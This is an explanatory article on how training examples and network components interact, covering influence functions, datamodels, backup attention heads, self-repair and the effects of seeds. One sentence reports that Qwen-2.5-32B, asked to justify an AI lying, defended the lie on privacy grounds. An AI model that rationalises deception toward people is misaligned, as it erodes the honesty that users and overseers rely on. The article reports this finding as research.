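Koh, Ang and colleagues tested the sum on real data in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They trained logistic regression models, which predict a class from a weighted sum of the inputs, on five datasets, including spam emails, hospital records and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. They wanted to make the estimate as inaccurate as possible, so they filled most groups with examples that resembled each other or influenced a prediction in the same direction.

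The predicted effects were often far from the true ones and usually too small, but they ranked the groups accurately, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. Differences in group size probably helped, since a group with a quarter of the data tends to have a larger effect than one with a four-hundredth of it, regardless of how the members are scored. Koh and colleagues also construct counterexamples, so the accurate ranking depends on these datasets and is not guaranteed in general.

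Much of the error arises because H describes the curvature of the loss on the full training set, while the data left after removing a group constrain the weights less. The *one-step Newton approximation* recalculates H from the remaining examples, and its estimates were close to the true effects in these experiments. In the toy model, it gives the correct shift of −1. But it requires a new matrix inversion for every group.

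Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, avoid the new inversion by expanding the shift in the weights to second order in ε. Their additional term is the first-order shift multiplied by

p/(1 − p) · (I − H⁻¹H_S),

where p is the group's share of the training set, H_S is the group's average Hessian and I is the identity matrix. The term is zero if the group has the same curvature as the whole training set. Otherwise it contains products of one example's gradient with another example's Hessian, which a sum of separate scores can't contain. The second-order part grows with the square of p, so it hardly matters for one example among thousands.

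Basu and colleagues tested their correction to the influence function with logistic regression on a handwritten-digit dataset. When they removed half of the examples, the correction improved by over 55% the correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining. Neither the original influence function nor the corrected version gave good estimates on deep networks. The theory assumes a bowl-shaped training loss with a single minimum, which deep networks don't have.

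### Curvature in the behaviour score

Heo and colleagues leave the shift in the weights as a plain sum and correct the second step instead. They expand the behaviour score to second order:

f(without S) − f(with S) ≈ (1/N) ∇f · u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S.

Here u_S is the sum of the uᵢ, and H_f is the Hessian of the behaviour score with respect to the weights. Multiplying out the last term gives a number for each pair of examples:

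κ(a, b) = u_aᵀ H_f u_b.

The joint estimate for two examples differs from the sum of their separate estimates by κ(a, b)/N². If the behaviour score curves upwards in every direction, as a loss does around its minimum, κ is positive when the two examples shift the weights in similar directions and negative when the directions are opposite. Where the score curves downwards, the signs reverse.

Estimating the effect of adding examples instead of removing them flips the sign of the first term but not the second. Adding up individual scores therefore overstates the gain from adding helpful near-duplicates and understates the loss from removing them. Helpful near-duplicates all push the weights towards a lower loss, and the slope flattens on the way down, so each new copy helps less. Removing them pushes the weights back up a steepening slope, so each removal raises the loss more. In the toy model,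 adding one more example at 2 lowers the test loss by 0.087. Adding five lowers it by 0.28, less than the 0.43 estimated by multiplying the single effect by five.

By the usual definitions, near-duplicate examples are redundant when a developer adds them and synergistic when a developer removes them, so it is safer to call them "near-duplicates".

The toy model also shows what the estimator leaves out. These are four ways to calculate the effect of removing all five 2s:

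| Calculation | Shift in θ | Rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of influence scores | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Heo and colleagues | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| True shift, straight-line behaviour score | −1 | 1 |
| Retraining | −1 | 1.5 |

The pairwise term closes only an eighth of the gap, because the method still assumes that the examples' effects on the weights add up.

Heo and colleagues say sums underestimate the effect of removing similar examples because they omit the pairwise term. This can be only part of the explanation, because Koh and colleagues found the same underestimation when they measured a linear model's raw prediction. That prediction is linear in the weights, so H_f and the pairwise term are both zero, and the whole error comes from the shift in the weights. Koh and colleagues found one exception, among groups whose removal is predicted to lower the test loss. For these groups, the two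 corrections act in opposite directions, because the weights move further than predicted but the loss falls less steeply as they move.

### Same label, different label

For logistic regression with two classes, κ has an exact formula:

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a)(σ_b − y_b) · ⟨x_a, x_b⟩.

The label y is 0 or 1, σ is the probability the model gives to label 1, and the last factor measures the similarity of the two inputs, weighted by the two Hessians. The errors σ − y have the same sign if the labels agree and opposite signs if they differ. Two similar examples with the same label therefore have a positive κ and are redundant. Two similar examples with different labels have a negative κ, so the benefit of adding both exceeds the sum of their separate scores.

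Heo and colleagues extend this to deep classifiers by replacing each input with the gradient of the network's logits. The signs stay the same under three conditions: the two gradients are nearly equal, the weighting has no negative directions, and the model favours the correct classes. In their worked case with K classes, redundancy within a class is K − 1 times as strong as complementarity between classes, which would be nine times as strong for ten classes. On three image datasets, pairs from the same class had the highest average κ, and pairs from different classes that look alike had the lowest.

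They connect the result to the familiar idea that similar examples from different classes mark the boundary between those classes. That is plausible, but κ can also be negative when a pair marks no useful boundary. Suppose two examples have identical inputs and opposite labels, and the model gives each label a probability of 50%. Their effects on the weights cancel, so adding both changes nothing. κ is still negative because each example's separate estimate includes a curvature penalty that disappears when the two cancel. A search for complementary pairs could therefore turn up labelling mistakes.

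### Does the pairwise term help in practice?

Heo and colleagues first compared the estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they used 50 groups of training examples. Each group consisted of one random example and the 399 others for which the model's output was most similar (99 others for the smallest dataset).

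The pairwise term improved the rank correlation in all six combinations, by as much as 0.67. Without it, the correlation ranged from strong on handwritten digits to almost zero on the harder ones. All groups in a combination had the same size, so size could not improve the ranking, although it probably did for Koh and colleagues. But the groups were also similar by design, and a sum is least accurate in that case, so the gain for ordinary groups is likely to be smaller.

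The correction by Basu and colleagues was unstable in this test. Adding it to the new estimator either made little difference or made the results much worse, although correcting both steps gives the exact answer in the toy model. Heo and colleagues explain that a neural network's weights may not change smoothly as training examples count for less, so a second-order expansion of the weights' path is unreliable. Interactions in the weights themselves therefore remain hard to estimate for deep networks.

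The second test used the estimator to select training data. The algorithm adds one example at a time, always choosing the candidate with the lowest value of

−(1/N) ∇f · u + (1/N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u + (1/2N²) uᵀ H_f u,

where u belongs to the candidate and S is the set chosen so far. The first term rewards candidates that lower the loss on their own, the second penalises similarity to earlier choices, and the third depends only on the candidate. From a pool of about 270,000 examples of instructions with answers, the algorithm chose 13,534 for each of seven tasks. Heo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on each selection.

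They compared it with random selection, additive influence and three other methods. LESS compares gradient directions, while RDS+ and NV-Embed select text similar to the task. GSM8K and AQuA, shown separately here, are sets of mathematical problems.

| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 57.31 |
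| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 61.09 |
| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 61.82 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 52.69 | 30.94 | 66.85 |

Selecting examples by additive influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks. In a smaller experiment on images, the highest-scoring examples came from only a few classes, which may explain the poor results. The pairwise term kept the classes as varied as in a random sample, and added only about 0.07 GPU-hours per task to the 31 that both versions needed.

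The gains are uneven across datasets. Half of the improvement over additive influence comes from GSM8K. AQuA questions have five options, so scores below 9% are worse than guessing and may reflect wrongly formatted answers more than bad arithmetic. Without AQuA, the lead over the next-best method falls from 3.9 points to 2.1. None of the competing methods penalises similarity among the chosen examples, so the experiment is good evidence that such a penalty helps, but weaker evidence that κ measures interactions accurately.

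### Why linear datamodels fit so well

Influence functions rely on derivatives at one set of weights, whereas datamodels rely on actual training runs. For example, Ilyas and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to models trained on random halves of CIFAR-10. Its nearly perfect fit seems hard to reconcile with strong interactions between training examples.

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes exactly what such a regression learns in terms of Fourier coefficients. If each image is in the training set half the time, an image's weight in the best linear fit is its main effect. The error of the fit is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients of all groups of two or more images.

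Saunshi and colleagues can also estimate this error without fitting the datamodel. Their main tool is *noise stability*, which measures how closely two outputs agree when their inputs partly overlap. Suppose a second training set keeps each image's status (present or absent) with probability ρ and redraws it otherwise. Main effects contribute to the covariance between the two models' outputs in proportion to ρ, pairs in proportion to ρ², and triples in proportion to ρ³. When ρ is one half, the function is additive if the covariance is half of what identical training sets give, and any shortfall is due to interactions.

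A linear datamodel can fit random halves of the training set almost perfectly even when there is a large interaction between examples. Suppose a behaviour score is the square root of the number of relevant training examples, and there are 1,000 of them. Random halves almost always contain between 450 and 550. Over that range the square root is nearly a straight line, so a linear datamodel reaches an R² above 0.999. The same datamodel predicts that deleting all 1,000 examples from the full training set lowers the score by 22.4, when the true drop is 31.6. A developer who suspects a whole set of documents needs to know the true drop, and testing the datamodel on random halves does not reveal this error.

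Methods for language models still commonly assume additivity. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. Its method learns small adjustments to a fixed model's activations, the numbers passed between layers, to imitate the effect of training on each of many overlapping subsets. It then searches for a short list of examples whose scores add up to the observed effects. Part of the training objective penalises adjustments whose effects don't add up, so the method suppresses interactions and can't measure them. Assuming additivity is understandable at this scale, since the largest experiment has about 11.4 million examples, which form 65 trillion pairs.

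When the language model Qwen-2.5-32B had to justify an AI lying, it defended the lie on grounds of privacy. Dagli and colleagues trace this defence to a "conjunction" of journalism about sentient AI and policy texts on data rights. Additive scores can show that both sources contributed, but not that the answer needed them together.

### Pairs of images in CIFAR-10

ProxySPEX, which uses decision trees to find interactions, can replace the weighted sum with a non-linear datamodel. Butler and colleagues applied it to the 300,000 training runs by Ilyas and colleagues and analysed 60 test images, six from each class. Even 300,000 runs is a small sample for 50,000 factors. Relative to the number of factors, it is between a fifth and a twentieth of the size of the samples they used for prompts.

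The redundant groups consisted of training images that closely resembled each other, and the synergistic groups often combined images from different classes. This pattern, found by retraining instead of using derivatives, fits the label result by Heo and colleagues. The similarity of the redundant images is some evidence that those interactions are real, because pairs chosen at random would rarely look alike. Synergistic pairs are harder to check by eye.

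Butler and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for separating synergy from redundancy is a heuristic. An image from the wrong class lowers the behaviour score, so they reverse the signs for groups that contain one. The strongest "synergy" for one frog image included bird images that were redundant with each other, because they also belonged to strong larger interactions.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. The reported values are Möbius coefficients, which describe a pair's effect when the other 49,998 images are absent. Every model in the data was trained on about 25,000 images, so these values extrapolate far beyond the experiment. Banzhaf interaction indices, which average a pair's effect over random halves of the training set, would describe the models that Ilyas and colleagues trained.

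With 1.25 billion pairs to choose from, some can also appear to interact by chance. Both members of a given pair are present in about 75,000 of the runs, so the standard error of their four-cell difference is about 0.7% of the behaviour score's standard deviation. But even if no pair interacted, the largest difference among all 1.25 billion would be around 4.5% of that standard deviation. The paper doesn't report an R² for this experiment, so it is unclear how much the trees improve on the weighted sum.

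### The order of training

A datamodel treats the training set as unordered, but training works through it in a sequence. Take two steps of gradient descent with step size η, first on example a and then on example b. By the time b has its turn, a has already moved the weights, so b's gradient is slightly different. The total change in the weights is approximately

−η g_a − η g_b + η² H_b g_a,

where H_b is the Hessian of the loss on b. In the reverse order, the last term is η² H_a g_b. Such products of a gradient and a Hessian also appear in the correction by Basu and colleagues, but here the order of the examples determines which product occurs. Each one is tiny, but a long training run has an enormous number of them.

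The optimiser also makes examples interact. Language models usually train with AdamW, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. On the first step, this division almost completely cancels the gradient's size. Two examples with identical gradients then move a weight about as far together as either would alone, even if the loss has no curvature. The effect is weaker later in training, when the running measure covers more steps.

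*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) analyses errors in methods that follow examples through the training run. It introduces a correction for AdamW to remove the main error from the training configuration. The attribution algorithm's own error depends on the learning rate and the length of the run.

*In-run Data Shapley* divides credit within one actual training run. If a batch of examples moves the weights by −η times the sum of its gradients, the behaviour score changes, to second order, by

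−η ∇f · Σ gᵢ + ½η² Σ gᵢᵀ H_f gⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs in the batch, including each example with itself. The Shapley value splits each pair's interaction equally, so example i gets

−η ∇f · gᵢ + ½η² gᵢᵀ H_f (sum of all gradients in the batch).

Adding these amounts over all steps gives the example's total credit. The second-order term has the same form as Heo and colleagues' pairwise term, but it covers only examples in the same batch. In one pass through 50,000 examples in batches of 64, two particular examples have about a 0.13% chance of sharing a batch. The calculation also takes the weights at the start of each step as given, so an early example gets no credit for changing what the model learns from later ones.

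Other methods try to include such delayed effects. *DATTRI-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists two, SOURCE and data value embeddings, that approximate how an example's influence spreads through later updates. A third, Simfluence, fits a simulator to records of past training runs and can predict the result of a different training order.

### Following influence through a whole run

MAGIC differentiates the behaviour score back through every training update. Its scores are exact derivatives for that run, but they are still first-order, so a group's score is the sum of its examples' scores. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) compared these scores with the results of retraining small language models with 86 million and 152 million weights.

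The training data was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four families: worked examples, single facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", descriptions in words, and short pieces of code. The training problems involved multiplying and then adding. The 200 test problems reversed this order, for example by taking 7, adding 45 and multiplying by 3.

The calculation failed over the full run of the smaller model. The derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over 30,518 steps. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the derivative's size fixed this, but the scores had rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 with the effects of retraining. With 12 retrained subsets for each correlation, neither is distinguishable from zero.

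Short stretches of training gave much higher correlations, between 0.86 and 0.99 over four 100-step windows on the larger model. The effects of removing small sets of text blocks were therefore close to additive in those windows. In a 400-step window on the smaller model, the correlation was −0.08, but that window also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause.

Even accurate scores applied only to the training run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new scores for the same blocks had rank correlations of only −0.01 to 0.09 with the old ones. A developer who finds that a document was influential in one run therefore has little reason to expect it to be influential in the next. Patterns at the level of the four families did replicate. Worked examples and single facts were more than twice as common among both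 the most helpful and the most harmful blocks as in the training data.

Summing scores can mislead for a large group, as the worked examples show. Their helpful and harmful scores nearly cancelled, so their average was close to zero. Yet when Lee and colleagues continued training without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same number of random blocks instead. The comparison is inexact because the scores concern the loss over 100 steps, while the deletion lasted for eight passes through the data. The worked examples also share the test's format, so the model may have lost the format as much as the arithmetic.

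Deleting a group of examples also changes the proportions of the remaining data. When part of the web text was deleted, the model solved 15 more problems than with random deletion. The web text may have been harmful, but the deletion also raised the share of arithmetic from 50% to 57%, which could explain the improvement.

Another experiment shows an interaction between stages of training. A model trained only on web text and one trained only on code both solved none of the test problems. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, the web-trained model solved 26 and the code-trained model solved 130, an interaction of 104 problems. The scores for the arithmetic stage predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly in both models, but they couldn't reveal this difference because they didn't cover the earlier text. Lee and colleagues didn't run the stages in reverse, so we don't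 know whether code would have helped as much after the arithmetic.

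## How do the parts of a network interact?

Ablating components doesn't require retraining, so researchers can test thousands of combinations. Testing combinations is useful because removing one component at a time can make even the most important ones look irrelevant.

### Backup heads in GPT-2

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. The behaviour score was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name, and it averaged 3.56.

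Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a *circuit*, a group of components that perform the task together. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and three *name-mover heads* copy the remaining name to the output. To check that they had found every name mover, they ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The score fell by only 5%.

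Other heads had taken over the job. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest effect after the ablation *backup name-mover heads*. Four already behaved much like name movers in the intact model, while the rest copied both names equally or favoured the wrong one.

### AND, OR and erasure

Name movers and their backups work roughly like a logical OR, since either group is enough for the task. The invented scores below compare this with two other ways parts A and B can interact. In an AND arrangement, the task needs both parts. In *erasure*, B cancels some of what A writes (70% in this example).

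| Arrangement | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Erasure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Removing a single part from the intact network reveals an AND, in which the parts need each other, but misses an OR, in which each part can back up the other. Restoring a single part to a network that lacks both reveals the OR but misses the AND. The OR and the erasure both have negative interactions, so the usual definition counts both as redundancy, even though B doesn't duplicate A in the erasure. Distinguishing them requires looking at the individual cells.

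Wang and colleagues designed a test for backup components missing from a circuit. They call a circuit *complete* if it still behaves like the whole model when they ablate the same heads from both. Suppose the model contains two sub-circuits joined by OR, so that either is enough to produce the behaviour, and a researcher has found only one. That sub-circuit matches the model perfectly, but ablating its heads from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works through the other sub-circuit.

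Their own circuit has 26 heads, which form 67 million subsets, so they could test only a few. When they ablated random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close. But when a search picked heads one by one to widen the gap between the circuit and the model, it found subsets with a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original score. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could identify what the heads had in common.

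A simpler circuit without the backups scored within 0.1 of the intact model, while the full circuit's score was 0.46 away. A close match to the intact model's score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes the backups.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from *dropout*, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so rewards redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-weight language model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

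In a transformer, every attention layer and every feed-forward layer (a block that processes each position separately) adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes its logits. One can therefore calculate a layer's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Ablation measures the *total effect*, which also includes any changes in later layers. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be larger because an ablation can also break later layers that depend on the missing output.

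When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 of 32, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before (backup). Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less (reduced erasure). Together, these effects restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, with reduced erasure accounting for more of the recovery at greater depth.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produced the output is responsible for it, or the layers that would have replaced that layer. In the OR row of the table, suppose A produces the output in the intact network and B would take over if A were removed. Direct effects give A the full credit of 1 and B 0, single ablations give both 0, and the Shapley value gives each a half. Direct effects are the best guide to how the model produced this output. A developer who wants to remove the behaviour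 also needs to know about B, because deleting A won't be enough.

### Self-repair in ordinary text

Factual prompts and sentences about Mary and John are narrow tests. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on general text, up to a million tokens at a time. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

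Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens there was almost no repair. On others the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, one can't correct an ablation result by assuming a standard repair rate.

Some of the repair doesn't involve any other component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after the ablation, and later components keep their outputs fixed, then

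change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the logit falls by less than half of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. (Elsewhere they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.)

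This part of the interaction is a side effect of the arithmetic, and its size depends on the baseline. For one head in a small model, setting the output to zero shrank the total on every token examined, while replacing it with the head's output from other text shrank the total on 91% of them. Zeroing a helpful head sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

A few neurons did much of the remaining repair through erasure. In Llama-7B, the most active of the 11,008 neurons in the last feed-forward layer often made up for a tenth of an ablated head's direct effect. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens, so a developer can't prevent this repair by switching off the same few neurons for every prompt.

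Rushing and Nanda saw the backup name movers copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so these heads aren't dedicated spares. When they gave the backup heads the input that the main name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names as well. This suggests that several heads can copy names, and that the first to do so removes the signal the others respond to. However, Rushing and Nanda note informally that heads for basic operations, such as continuing a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

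### Layers that correct their neighbours

In several newer models, layers counteract each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of different layers in seven families of open models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

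In five model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. These values are large, because the similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is almost never as far from 0 as 0.1. Layers further apart showed no opposition. The pattern was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the network learns it.

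To test whether a layer causes the next layer's response, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's output before the next layer read it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it made the next layer write in the direction of the missing output instead, especially early in the network, which looks like self-repair. The next layer also opposed the output selectively, tending to cancel some of its strongest directions almost completely and to strengthen others by about half.

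Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces several interpretations of the text and the next layer removes the ones that don't fit, but they didn't test this. They measured the directions of outputs, not their effect on the model's answers. GPT-2 doesn't show the pattern, so the pattern can't explain the backup name movers. Still, it suggests caution in crediting a layer with what it writes, since the next layer may erase it.

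### Fitting an additive model to ablations

Despite these interactions, a simple sum can predict the results of ablations fairly well. Shah and colleagues' method, COAR, ablates a random 5% or 10% of a network's components, records the behaviour score and repeats this many times. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores, with one weight per component. Fitting any simple function to ablation results in this way is called *component modelling*.

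They tested three image classifiers. The last three columns show how well each method's scores correlated with the true results of new random ablations.

| Network | Components | Ablations used by COAR | COAR | Ablating one at a time | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 82,944 | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

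If the components acted independently, the effects of ablating them one at a time would add up and the correlation would be 1. The correlations of 0.34 to 0.65 are therefore direct evidence that they interact. COAR does better because each of its weights averages a component's effect over many states of the other components.

A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to an R² of about 0.56, which leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. Some of this is probably noise in the fit rather than the effect of interactions, because COAR used fewer than three ablations per estimated weight for the transformer.

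COAR's good fit is also very weak evidence about any particular group of components. When 5% of components are missing, a given pair is missing together in one run out of 400. If GPT-2's heads were ablated at the same rate, the three name movers and eight backups would all be missing together about once in 200 trillion runs. The fit gets worse as more components are ablated. For ResNet-50, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48 when Shah and colleagues ablated 10% of components instead of 5%.

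### Attention heads in Llama

Butler and colleagues used ProxySPEX, their tree-based search, to look for interactions among attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The behaviour score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about American history. They studied three groups of layers separately (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), with 96 heads in each group. They tested each group 5,000 times, setting the outputs of randomly chosen heads to zero each time, which took about two and a half hours per group on one GPU.

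They then used the results to prune the model. ProxySPEX and the additive LASSO were each used to select which heads to keep, and a third method took the best of 5,000 random selections of the same size. On 111 new questions, the heads selected with ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy at every level of pruning tested. This is good evidence that interactions help predict which heads the model can do without, although with so few questions, a single answer changes accuracy by about one percentage point.

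Interactions accounted for a larger share of the fitted function's variance as depth increased. Most of the increase came from interactions within a layer, even though each group of layers contains 3,072 pairs of heads from different layers and only 1,488 from the same layer.

Part of the within-layer share may come from how Butler and colleagues ablated the heads. After zeroing some heads in a layer, they scaled up the outputs of the others to compensate, doubling them if half the heads were gone. Each head's effect then depends on how many others in its layer remain, so the rescaling itself creates within-layer interactions. They rescaled all three groups in the same way, so this alone doesn't explain the rise with depth.

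The experiment covers 288 of the model's 1,024 heads and one school subject. Because it treats each group of three layers separately, it can't detect an interaction between a head in layer 2 and one in layer 31. Each random ablation removed about half of a group's heads, so the interaction shares describe a heavily damaged model more than the intact one.

### What gradients miss

Running thousands of ablations takes too long when a model is large. *Attribution patching* estimates every component's effect from a single gradient calculation. For each component, it multiplies the gradient of the behaviour score with respect to the component's output by the change an ablation would make to that output. The gradient column in the table of image classifiers shows results for a similar method that uses weights instead of outputs, which did worst of the three methods.

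One reason such estimates fail is *saturation*. Suppose the behaviour score is the smaller of 1 and a head's output, and the output is 3. A slight change in the output has no effect, so the gradient is zero, yet removing the head lowers the score from 1 to 0. Attention can also saturate. When a head gives 99% of its attention to one word, small changes to the head's input barely shift that attention, but a large change could redirect it completely.

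Effects can also cancel. If a head adds 1 to a logit and makes a later layer subtract 1, the gradient sums the two effects and the head scores zero. Averaging over prompts can similarly hide a head that helps on some prompts and harms on others.

Both problems have remedies. To deal with saturation, one can recompute the attention step exactly with the changed input and use gradients only for the rest of the network, or average the gradient along a path from the ablated output to the actual one, as Integrated Gradients does for inputs. To expose a cancelled effect, one can block the gradient through one later layer at a time, which leaves the head's direct contribution visible. Averaging the absolute values of the effects over prompts prevents opposite effects from cancelling. These methods need more computation than a single gradient but far less than ablating every component.

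None of these remedies recovers the interaction. Suppose two heads each output 1, and the score is the smaller of 1 and their sum. The plain gradient gives both heads zero. The path average gives each head a half, which correctly adds up to their joint effect of 1. But it also suggests that removing one head would lower the score by a half, when the score would not change, so a developer still has to ablate the two heads together.

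### Parts that one can remove in any combination

Heads and layers may not be the right parts to study. If a single computation is spread over three heads, ablating them will reveal strong interactions that arise only because the researcher treated the heads as separate parts. *Parameter decomposition* is an attempt to find better parts by splitting the weights themselves.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) wrote each weight matrix of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, as a sum of very simple matrices. About 10,000 of these simple matrices ended up in use, and the model needed 205 of them on average at each position in a text. Some of them spanned several attention heads.

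For each input, the training procedure identifies which pieces the output depends on. The remaining pieces must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. This is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Suppose one piece adds 1 to a logit and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so both could be classed as unnecessary under the weaker test. The stricter test makes both necessary, because removing either one alone changes the logit by 1.

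In terms of the value function, the requirement is that once the necessary pieces are present, f(S) stays the same whichever of the others are also present. The others then have no effects or interactions in that setting. When two pieces are joined by OR, they can't both be unnecessary, because removing both breaks the behaviour, but either one may count as necessary and the other as unnecessary. A decomposition could therefore satisfy the requirement while leaving a backup out of the explanation.

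Bushnaq and colleagues can't try removing every combination of unnecessary pieces, so they train on random combinations and on ones optimised to do as much damage as possible. Random removals raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. For the damaging combinations, they report the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from the original ones. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25.3 after 160 steps, compared with 67.2 when they set all the model's weight matrices to zero.

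Some combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts matter a great deal. The circuit for Mary and John, too, held up under random ablations but failed when a search chose which heads to ablate. Random ablations are a good test of how parts usually combine, but they are likely to miss a strong interaction that only a rare combination reveals. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to attacks that search for such combinations isn't necessarily desirable.

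## Does the effect of training data depend on the architecture and the starting model?

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same arithmetic training helped a model first trained on code far more than one first trained on web text. So a developer who traces a behaviour to some documents in one model can't assume that those documents would have the same effect in the next model, which may differ in its starting weights, size or design. To find out, the developer has to train several networks and compare them.

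### Crossed and nested designs

The smallest suitable experiment trains two architectures on two datasets in all four combinations, which is called a *crossed design*. The interaction is the gap in behaviour between models trained on the two datasets under one architecture, minus the same gap under the other.

Published models rarely form such a grid. Suppose one company trains two transformers, on corpora 1 and 2, and another trains two models on corpora 3 and 4 using Mamba, a newer architecture that carries forward a running summary of the text. This design is *nested*, since each corpus is used with only one architecture. If changing the corpus changes the transformers' score by 2 points and the Mamba models' score by 10, Mamba may be more sensitive to its data, or corpora 3 and 4 may differ more from each other than corpora 1 and 2 do. Repeating the runs wouldn't show which explanation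 is right, because nobody has trained a transformer on corpora 3 and 4.

A crossed design with one run per cell has a different problem. The random *seed*, a number that typically fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, also affects the result. With a single run in each cell, this effect can look exactly like an interaction. Each cell therefore needs several runs with different seeds, so that one can separate the terms in

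score = average + architecture effect + data effect + interaction + deviation of this run.

Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect of the data takes four times as many runs. If runs within a cell have standard deviation σ and each of the four cells has n runs, the standard error is σ/√n for the main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction, measured as the four-cell difference.

Testing each trained model more thoroughly is no substitute. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without a memory, using the same 30 training seeds for both designs, and tests every agent repeatedly on the same set of maps. With s seeds, m maps and r repetitions, the variance of a design's average score is

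(seed variance)/s + (map variance)/m + (seed × map variance)/(sm) + (test noise)/(smr).

More repetitions shrink only the last term. A developer with one trained model per design has s = 1, so the seed variance is not reduced, no matter how many test questions the model answers.

### How much the seed matters

The size of the seed's effect can depend on both architecture and data. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) has 50 runs for each combination of three image classifiers and three datasets. For a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Tiny, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.13 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on another dataset, the smallest and largest values among the nine combinations. If all four combinations in a two-by-two comparison had a standard deviation of 0.69 points, the standard error of the interaction would be 0.8 points with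 three runs per combination and 0.2 with 50.

Seeds can matter far more in fine-tuning. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and built new corpora to raise their accuracy. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured.

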